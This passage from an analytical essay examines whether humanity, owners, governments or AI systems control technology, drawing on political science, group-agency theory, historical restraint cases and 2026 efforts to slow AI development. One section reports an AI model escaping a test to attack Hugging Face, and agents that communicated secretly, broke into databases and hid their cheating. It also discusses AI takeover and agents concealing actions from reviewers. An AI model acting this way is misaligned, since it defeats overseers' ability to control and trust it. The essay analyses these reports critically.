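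Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* also questions the motives of people who warn about superintelligence. It argues that those who warn most loudly are building it, and that their warnings turn questions about layoffs, bias and corporate accountability into abstract puzzles. This may well describe some of the publicity. But a company can benefit from a warning that is true, and many people who give such warnings own no AI company. Regulators can also examine present harms and the risk of losing control together, for example by asking an insurer why its model rejects so many claims and whether anyone could stop the model if it malfunctioned.

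### Control through ownership

On a sharper version of the tool view, a few people control the rest because they own the tools. Someone who holds this view can accept Mechanize's prediction that automation will come whatever anyone wants, because the owners still decide where to install the machines, how quickly to do so and who gets the savings. When a warehouse automates, its owners could use the same robots to give staff a three-day week or to put them out of work. On this view, most people lose their agency because ownership of automation is unequal.

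This argument treats several kinds of power as if they were one. A warehouse owner controls the robots and, during working hours, has a good deal of control over the staff. The owner has much less control over customers, and none over the town council without turning money into political influence. Political scientists have tried to measure whether owners can usually do that.

The best-known attempt is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which major interest groups were for or against the change. They then checked whether the government had adopted it within four years.

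Gilens and Page estimated that the preferences of average citizens, considered alone, had an effect of 0.64 on policy. When they put average citizens, affluent people and interest groups into the same equation, the estimate for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Average citizens often got what they wanted, apparently because affluent people wanted it too.

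Critics answered that this agreement makes it very hard to separate the two groups' influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of the middle class and of the rich agreed on about 90 per cent of questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Peter Enns (2015) argued that, because the two groups' opinions are so similar, policy is roughly what it would be if politicians listened only to the middle class.

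The 185 disputed questions are the most useful here because they show whose preferences prevail when groups disagree. If the rich controlled policy, one would expect a more lopsided split than 53 to 47, but this split isn't good evidence of equal influence either. Most proposed changes fail, so the side that prefers the status quo tends to win without doing anything, and counting questions gives a minor regulation the same weight as a major tax cut. All three groups' preferences together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in which proposals passed. The study also provides little evidence about AI's owners, since a household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, too little to buy a data centre.

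AI policy is a more recent example. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, while President Trump opposes binding regulation. This gap fits Gilens and Page's conclusion. But Wiblin also thinks that anger about AI contributed to the Democrats' large victory in the November 2026 congressional elections. If he is right, voters who can't get a policy may still be able to remove the politicians who refused it.

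In *The Network of Global Corporate Control* (2011), Stefania Vitali, James Glattfelder and Stefano Battiston traced who owned shares in whom, starting from 43,060 transnational companies in a 2007 database. These links matter because control can pass down a chain of companies. If an investor owns 60 per cent of one company, which owns 60 per cent of a second, the investor has a claim to only 36 per cent of the second company's profits but can outvote all other shareholders at both.

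After adding up such chains, Vitali and colleagues estimated that 737 shareholders held 80 per cent of the control over the value of all these companies. A core of 147 companies, three-quarters of them financial firms, held nearly 40 per cent and owned most of one another's shares. The biggest shareholders had about ten times as much control as expected from their wealth alone.

The usual objection is that owning shares in a company isn't the same as directing it. Many of the largest holders were fund managers, who invest other people's savings in thousands of companies and seldom tell any of them what to make. The calculation measures votes that shareholders could cast, and doesn't show that the 147 companies ever agreed on a goal. Lehman Brothers was among the top 50 holders in the 2007 data, but its place in the network didn't give it enough control to prevent its bankruptcy a year later.

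A single person can control an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of the votes at Meta with a minority of its shares, so other shareholders can't outvote him. But even formal control may not be enough. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The engineers had more leverage than the board because the company depended on their work. If AI takes over more of that work, engineers may have less leverage over future boards, and ownership would then bring more control than it does now.

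### Whether owners could choose otherwise

An owner who must match competitors is in much the same position as the fish farmer who can't afford to run a filter because his competitors don't. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a global pause in AI development would fail because each company and government would gain by breaking the agreement, and nobody could force a large country to comply. This seems to conflict with Mueller's essay for the same organisation. If people decide what AI does, they could presumably decide to wait. The two positions are compatible only if owners control their own companies but nobody controls the industry as a whole.

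Owners can also limit their own future choices. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. If so, roughly $414 billion will fall due whether or not the company pauses, and after a stock market listing its shareholders will expect a return on that spending. Its leaders chose to sign these contracts, but each one makes it harder for them to choose differently later, even though some of them have publicly called for a slower pace.

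Yet Anthropic did refuse a powerful customer, the US Department of Defense. Their contract barred the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. Officials wanted looser terms. Anthropic gave way on some limits but kept those two, according to the former White House adviser Dean Ball in Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. The department responded in early 2026 by dropping the company and labelling Claude a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for firms such as China's Huawei.

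The Anthropic dispute shows that an owner can refuse to supply something, and that a government can punish it for refusing. If a rival would supply what Anthropic refused to, then Anthropic controlled only its own involvement. In *Locked Down*, Leicht points out that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and expects them to do the same with AI. In that case, owners would keep control only until officials decided to take it.

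Owners have the most freedom when a choice puts them at little disadvantage to their rivals. They can usually decide whom to hire, which charities to fund and whether to show advertisements to children, and a very profitable company can afford more such choices than a struggling one. As with the fish farms, owners also have more freedom when there are few of them. The claim that a few owners are in control is therefore most plausible in markets where ownership is most concentrated, which are also where competition explains the least about what owners do.

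### Whether "tool" still describes AI

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can now work for hours or days without supervision, and it doesn't always do what people tell it. Leicht writes that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test and, without instruction, carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* adds that the agents secretly communicated through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The article, which is sceptical of predictions of catastrophe, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It still calls AI a powerful tool, and says that software needn't be autonomous to do terrible damage.

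Mueller could reply that this was another runaway train, for which OpenAI is responsible. But a runaway train stays on its rails, so a barrier in the right place will stop it, whereas an agent that meets a barrier may try another route. Its owner has to anticipate many routes and, by Ashby's law, needs more ways to respond the more routes there are. This is true whether or not the agent has purposes of its own, so the dispute over that question doesn't settle how hard AI systems are to control.

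The incident is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling AI without aligning it isn't particularly hard, since a leading developer failed to do it during a test. It is weaker evidence against their broader view, because they never said that companies would take enough care, and a company's careless use of controls doesn't show that the controls can't work.

Mueller's final safeguard is that these machines have an off switch. The switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and an agent that hides what it has done makes that harder to know in time. A company that reviews an agent's work every Friday may control it from week to week but have no control over what it does on Tuesday night. How much this matters depends on what the agent can access between reviews.

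## Whether humanity can act as one agent

A company can switch off one of its AI agents because somebody there has the authority to decide for the whole company, but nobody has the authority to decide for humanity. Being in control includes setting goals, which only an agent can do. If humanity isn't an agent, "humanity is in control" can mean at most that various people and organisations each control something.

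The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that all talk of what groups believe or want was shorthand of this kind. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law, for example, just means that most workers are. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, replies that this is true of many groups but not all. The people walking down a street have no collective view beyond their separate views, but a court or a trade union can reach a judgement that most of its members reject, and then act on it.

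### What makes a group an agent

In Pettit's account, a group agent has a shared purpose and forms judgements and intentions that serve it. These have to fit together over time. If the group finds evidence against something it believes, it must tend to drop the belief, and if it wants a result and judges that some action will bring it about, it must tend to take that action. It doesn't need eyes or a memory of its own, because its members can see and remember for it. It needs views only on matters relevant to its purpose, so a chess club has to judge whether it can afford new clocks but doesn't need a view on whether there is life on Mars.

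A group that forms its judgements by voting, the obvious method, can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List explain the problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) using three judges who hear a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour was of a kind that would breach it.

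| | Valid contract? | Behaviour that would breach it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. But if the court takes the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This happens because a different pair of judges accepts each premise, and only Judge 3 accepts both. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, because the court must choose between following the majority on every question and being consistent.

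Requiring a larger majority wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the court wants a rule that always gives an answer, whatever combination of consistent views the judges hold. The rule must also count all the judges equally and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. In the table, three statements have two supporters each: that there was a valid contract, that the behaviour would breach it, and that the defendant isn't liable. The rule must therefore accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the court contradicts itself as before. If it rejects them, the court finds no contract and no breach but still holds the defendant liable. List and Pettit proved that no such rule can guarantee consistency for any group of two or more people.

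A group can also run into this problem by taking one decision at a time. Suppose a political party has three members. The first wants to hold taxes down, spend more on defence and cut everything else. The second also wants to hold taxes down, but would cut defence to spend more on everything else. The third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is coherent. But if the party votes on taxes in March, defence in June and other spending in September, it will promise to spend more on everything without raising taxes. It could then drop one of its promises, but Pettit points out that nobody would take the party seriously if it did so every time.

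### What a group gives up to be consistent

A group that wants to be consistent has to give something up. It can let a chairperson or a small board decide, but then its members no longer count equally. It can leave some questions open, which is easier for a debating society than for a court. Or its members can talk until their disagreements are more orderly. If they line up from left to right, with all the supporters on one side and all the opponents on the other for every question, majority voting produces the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent because that person is. But no group can count on its members lining up this way.

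Many groups instead vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. The court would then find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit also describe a worker-owned company whose members must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each of three workers might reject a different premise, so that every premise still has two votes in favour. If they vote on the premises, the company gives up a pay rise that all its members wanted to keep. Pettit takes cases like this to show that a group's judgements can be its own, since no member shares the company's conclusion.

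Some philosophers object that this overlooks tactics. If Judge 1 knows that the court will vote on the premises, he can vote that there was no valid contract, even though he believes there was one, and the defendant will win. The court's judgement about the contract then results from his tactical vote, and an observer who treated the court as a single mind would miss that explanation. This is a good reason to study the members when explaining how a group reached its view. It doesn't show that the group has no view, because the ruling still binds the defendant and guides later courts, whatever Judge 1 privately thought.

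### Companies, states and mathematicians

Most companies meet Pettit's conditions fairly well. Directors have the authority to keep a company's decisions consistent, though shareholders can revolt. Chin and colleagues give the example of Klarna, a payments company. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it then shrank its workforce. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. It had a goal, learned how it was doing and changed course, as an agent would.

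A company is less of an agent when its staff don't properly follow its procedures. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took to mock the country's democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments. Somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it up for approval, and an AI tool had allegedly written it. Apparently, nobody at the company had considered what the advertisement meant before it ran.

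States can pursue goals on a much larger scale. The United States government set out to put a person on the moon, and the Apollo programme employed up to 400,000 people. But states also work against themselves. The US surgeon general warned in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, yet the government kept propping up the price that American farmers got for tobacco until 2004. People also work against themselves, for example when they buy cigarettes while trying to quit. The government was still an agent despite this conflict, though a less effective one in this area.

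Chin and colleagues also say some research communities can set and reach goals without a chief executive. Their main example is Nicolas Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in France in the 1930s. The group aimed to restate modern mathematics rigorously and abstractly, and its members met regularly to criticise each other's drafts. Any member could veto a text, so some books took many years to finish. In List and Pettit's terms, the group stayed consistent by leaving questions open until everyone agreed.

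Mathematics as a whole is a harder case. Nobody can say exactly who belongs to it, and nobody gave it a goal. Chin and colleagues nevertheless infer from what mathematicians do that the field has the goal of discovering mathematical truths. This is a generous way to attribute goals, since one could equally infer that the fish farmers who dump their waste have the collective goal of a dirty lake. One can distinguish a goal from a mere result by asking whether the group would change what it does if it stopped getting that result. Mathematicians pass this test to some extent, because they withdraw a theorem when somebody finds a mistake in the proof. The fish farmers would keep dumping even if the lake stayed clean, because dumping saves them the cost of a filter.

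### Humanity

Chin and colleagues say that humanity differs from these groups in kind as well as in size. It has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing with, persuading and imitating each other, and from markets and competition between ideas. Yet Chin and colleagues write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history. They describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future.

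The evidence for this capacity is mixed. Chin and colleagues mention the Millennium Development Goals, which the United Nations adopted on humanity's behalf. One of these was to halve the share of people in extreme poverty by 2015, and the world met it about five years early. But much of the fall happened in China, whose rapid growth began two decades before the UN set the goal, so meeting the goal doesn't necessarily show that humanity acted as a group to achieve it.

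The ozone layer is a better example. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it is gradually recovering, which makes a complete control loop. Strictly speaking, the agent was a group of governments bound by a treaty, but nearly every country joined, and a group agent needs views only on matters that concern its purpose. Humanity therefore came close to acting as one agent in this area.

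Chin and colleagues go too far when they say that humanity occasionally decides to go to war. Wars happen because governments make separate decisions, and no one decides for both sides. In Quinton's sense, the two fish farmers collectively want a clean lake, but they have no way to decide jointly. Most people presumably want to avoid a catastrophic war, but that doesn't make humanity an agent that is trying to avoid one.

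### Whether anyone can control a social system

Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that nobody controls social systems, so organising humanity better wouldn't help. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that modern society consists of separate systems such as law, politics, science and the economy. Each is "autopoietic", meaning that it produces itself. Courts, for example, make new law from statutes and earlier rulings, and consider only what existing law lets them treat as relevant. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies Luhmann's theory to AI, explains that on this view no social system can determine what another does. A parliament can tax carbon, but firms treat the tax as a cost and respond in whatever way makes business sense to them, so some may cut their emissions and others may move abroad.

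Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues quote at length, argue that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, which means prompting a change without choosing what it will be. According to a University of Cambridge article, Watson applies this idea to generative AI. When users find an unexpected way round a chatbot's restrictions, its developers adjust the program, but the users don't choose the adjustment. Watson and Brezovec call control a fantasy that is collapsing and recommend "attunement" instead, which means intervening in ways that fit how a system already works.

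Luhmann's theory also makes it hard to see humanity as a single agent. Critical Legal Thinking's *Niklas Luhmann* (2022) explains that, under this theory, no one can survey the whole of society from a neutral standpoint, although people can still make collective decisions. *Social systems*, a paper that builds on Luhmann, argues that social systems are literally capable of cognition. If so, humanity might contain many minds larger than a person's without having a mind as a whole.

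Chin and colleagues reply that the dispute is partly about words. Someone who practises attunement watches how a system behaves, changes the conditions it operates under and sees what happens. That is very close to what Chin and colleagues call control, since they think someone can control people indirectly through limits and incentives. They also argue that if nothing counts as control, we can no longer distinguish a government that can steer its economy from one that can't.

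This reply is convincing but limited. A thermostat controls a room's temperature without directing each molecule of air. Similarly, a central bank doesn't tell each shopper what to buy, but raises interest rates, watches prices and adjusts. *Mind the Gap!* also notes the objection that Luhmann separates his systems too rigidly. Central banks illustrate this objection well because they belong to both politics and the economy.

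But part of the disagreement is about facts. Watson and Brezovec also say that political systems are prone to sudden shifts, and a controller can't correct for responses that keep changing unpredictably. Britain's inflation stayed fairly close to its 2 per cent target for most of the 2010s, then reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. The Bank of England's control was real but limited, and nobody could have worked out the limit in advance from a definition of control. Humanity faces the same problem on a larger scale, and it has no equivalent of a central bank for most of the things it might want to steer.

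### What AI could take from "us"

If humanity isn't an agent, it has no control for AI to take. But AI systems could still take control from each government, company and household until nobody had any left. Similarly, a burglar who robs every house on a street has stolen from everyone who lives there, even though the street itself owned nothing. After such a takeover, "AI took control from us" would be true of nearly all people and groups taken separately, though not of humanity as a whole.

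The ozone case suggests that humanity can act as one agent to a small degree, in a few areas and for limited periods. If so, humanity has some control that AI could take, though less than the phrase "humanity's control over its future" implies. AI could end governments' ability to agree on a common danger and act on it, for example by making decisions faster than they can negotiate. On most other matters, such as the overall direction of technology, a claim about losing control would still have to refer to particular people and groups.

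Humanity might also become more of an agent, since Kulveit argues that coordination could improve. An AI system that seized power before then would deprive people of control they had not yet gained, much as a trustee who spends a child's inheritance takes money the child has never held. It would be slightly inaccurate to say that AI took control from us, but the control lost could be greater than what humanity has today.

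But greater unity wouldn't necessarily give people more control. Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has survived shocks partly because its many institutions fail for unrelated reasons, and that a single decision-maker's mistake could affect everyone at once. List and Pettit also show that a group can be consistent if it adopts one member's judgements. A world dictator could make humanity an agent in this way. If an AI system then overthrew the dictator, it would have taken control from humanity, although most people would already have lost control to the dictator.

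## Whether people can stop or redirect a technology

Even if humanity isn't a single agent, some people may be able to change its course. Who runs a country should make a large difference if a few powerful people are in control, but little difference if Tolstoy was right about Napoleon.

### Whether leaders make a difference

Ordinary changes of government are poor evidence on this question, because the economy affects who governs. Voters tend to re-elect governments during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or in accidents, since a heart attack is no more likely before a recession than before a boom. They found 105 deaths in office among national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. They left out the 28 assassinations, which an economic crisis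 might have provoked, and could use 57 of the other 77 deaths.

For each leader's death, Jones and Olken compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after. Growth also varies by chance, so they had to work out how much change to expect from chance alone. If σ is the standard deviation of a country's growth from year to year, a five-year average has a variance of σ²/5, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/5. They divided the square of each change by 2σ²/5 and averaged the results. This average, called J, should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31.

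They attributed the excess to differences between each leader and the next. Let θ be the effect on annual growth of having a leader one standard deviation better than average. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to the quality of the next, then

J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so θ is 6 × √(0.31/5), or about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a decade, that would make a country roughly 15 per cent richer.

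If leaders made no difference, a J this high would occur about 6 per cent of the time. In a second test, which ranked each change against changes in the same country at other times, the figure was just under 2 per cent. As a check, Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, and found nothing unusual.

The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. For the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. Autocrats who ruled without political parties seemed to matter most, though there were only nine. China's economy grew an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year after his death.

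This is good evidence that dictators matter, contrary to Tolstoy. It is weaker evidence that democratic leaders don't, because the method detects only differences between a leader and the successor. When the Australian prime minister Harold Holt drowned in 1967, the same coalition stayed in power. An election that replaces one party with another might change much more. It is also hard to identify which leaders made the difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant.

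A leader can cause a change without controlling it. Mao wanted China to overtake Britain in steel production, but his policies led to famine. J measures how much growth changes in either direction, and on average growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died. A series of leaders could therefore produce a high J even if each missed their economic goals in a different way. The study also doesn't show whether a leader can hold back a technology that other countries are adopting.

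### Four cases of restraint

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases that manufacturers put in fridges, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop production by 1996.

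The treaty also reduced what countries could gain by staying out. Members agreed not to trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. In the example of the two fish farms, any penalty of more than $100 a month for dumping would make filtering profitable, whatever the other farmer did. Competitive pressure was already fairly weak, because no country's security depended on CFCs and the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Somebody later broke the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell again.

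Many countries banned human cloning before anyone had done it. The bans came soon after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult, in February 1997. In 2005 the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban in a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal law against human cloning. Researchers in China cloned monkeys in 2018 by a method similar to the one used for Dolly, but no birth of a cloned person has been confirmed.

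Human cloning fits an image that Jedlička borrows from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. There was little competitive pressure to clone people, because any advantage would take decades to appear and most parents don't want a cloned child. But this kind of restraint works only if nearly everyone who could break it chooses not to. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui violated a widely shared norm when he announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison only after the twins were born.

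President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, came into force in 1975 but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

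The United States kept to the ban for years while the Soviet Union broke it, and suffered no visible disadvantage. This suggests that the real competitive pressure was weak. Yet Soviet planners behaved as if it were strong, apparently because they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could show the other that it had stopped. A country that fears a rival's secret programme can keep developing a weapon even when the weapon is of little use.

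Civilian nuclear power is the most mixed of the four cases. Austria had finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf when voters narrowly rejected it in November 1978, and it never opened. Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut the last three in April 2023, while France continued to get most of its electricity from nuclear power. It is harder to say that anyone in the United States chose restraint. Electricity companies there had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

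Giving up nuclear power did cause harm. Assadi counts illness and lost working hours from fossil fuel pollution among the harms of restricting it, since nuclear power is generally safer. But these harms are spread over decades, and no rival could use them to defeat Austria or Germany. Voters can also stop a technology without getting what they wanted, since a country that closes its reactors for safety and burns more coal instead may end up less safe.

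In all four cases, those who held back risked little, so the cases are weak evidence about technologies that decide wars or dominate markets. Nuclear weapons are a harder test, as Barnett and colleagues argued. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Many others did without them because of alliances, inspections and pressure from the existing nuclear powers, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. Countries have shown considerable restraint despite strong incentives to build these weapons, though nobody has managed to eliminate them.

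### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects any attempt to restrain a technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. The first planners to make room for cars could have designed towns differently, but they couldn't foresee the traffic and suburbs of the 1960s. By the time planners could see these effects, people had bought houses that they could reach only by car.

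While people wait for information about a technology's effects, they lose options for controlling it. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that would let them spot mistakes quickly and correct them at little expense. He did not conclude that control was impossible.

Technological momentum, the difficulty of leaving a system once people have invested in it, explains why the responses shrink. The American historian Thomas Hughes, who developed the idea, studied German chemists who learned before the First World War to make ammonia with hydrogen at high pressure. Their company had built expensive plants and trained specialists in the method. The equipment had no goals, but the people who owned and ran it had strong reasons to keep it in use, so they looked for other uses for the method, including making petrol from coal. The petrol was too expensive to compete with imports, and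 in 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, made an agreement with Hitler's government that guaranteed a price for it.

Both ideas have exceptions. Governments banned CFCs after they had been on sale for half a century, and the ban worked because a few companies made most of them and could sell something else. Governments also banned cloning when it was barely possible, and that ban worked because people objected to cloning itself and didn't need to know its long-term effects.

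### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to AI, since companies have already committed vast sums to it while its largest effects are still uncertain. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included senior executives. The signers warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, though they didn't call for one.

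*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the letter in full. The letter describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is useful testimony because some of the signers decide what their companies build, and they would probably know if anyone controlled the pace of the whole industry. But competition is also a convenient explanation for people who want to continue their work, so their testimony doesn't settle how strong the pressure is.

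OpenAI changed course twice that year. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. In both cases OpenAI exercised control in the ordinary sense by acting on what it had learned about its systems, but that control covered only its own training and one of its own releases, and the second delay was short.

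On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The gap is roughly what one would expect from the competition trap, since a company gives up less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

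The six-week delay may have only a tiny effect on the world, though six weeks isn't trivial in an industry where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks. Most of the delay would probably be lost because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and other companies haven't stopped. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China.

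Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches warns against reading much into the rise, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. Still, investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious sacrifice, so it is a poor test of whether Anthropic would hold back at a high cost.

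The same difficulty affects the evidence on how fast AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tests, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. A government that wanted to limit the pace of AI development would need data that didn't depend on the companies' permission.

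Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a more collective approach on the same day as Amodei's announcement. According to The Next Web, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. No company has yet bound itself to any limit, and until companies agree on a measure, they can't tell whether a rival has crossed one.

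### Who would do the slowing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that such plans serve the companies that propose them. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported that Sacks had made the same charge a year earlier, but thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Their sincerity doesn't fully answer the objection, because rules that a giant company can easily afford may ruin a small competitor, whatever the intent. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour preparing to pace AI but share part of this worry, and want to avoid any new regulator that might concentrate power in a few companies. If Sacks is right, slowing AI could show that somebody has control without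 giving most people any more control than before.

In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll doesn't show how much people would give up for a slower pace, and wanting one gives them control only if it can change the pace. Congress would still have to pass Amodei's proposals into law. A law could solve the competition trap between American companies, because the government can punish any that break it, but it couldn't bind companies in China.

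How much that matters depends on how much China relies on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the slowdown. This differs from the fish farmers' case, where the savings from dumping didn't depend on what the neighbour did.

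If that estimate is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than any such lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but argues that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world. Verification would also have to improve, or an agreement on AI might fail as the one on biological weapons did.

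The leading companies also might not stop even if they could. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". It argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason is about competition. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi), a reply, asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he wouldn't, Anthropic's decision to keep building AI isn't good evidence that competition has taken away the choice to stop. An agreement that let each side check on the others would help to show whether companies continue because of competition or because they want to, since a company that still opposed a pause could no longer cite its rivals as the reason.

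## Whether an AI system can be a controller

The case for slowing AI down rests partly on the fear that AI systems could take control. If Mueller is right that machines have no purposes of their own, an AI that ruined people's lives would be a force rather than a controller. Telling the two apart requires a way to find out whether a system has goals.

### A causal test for agency

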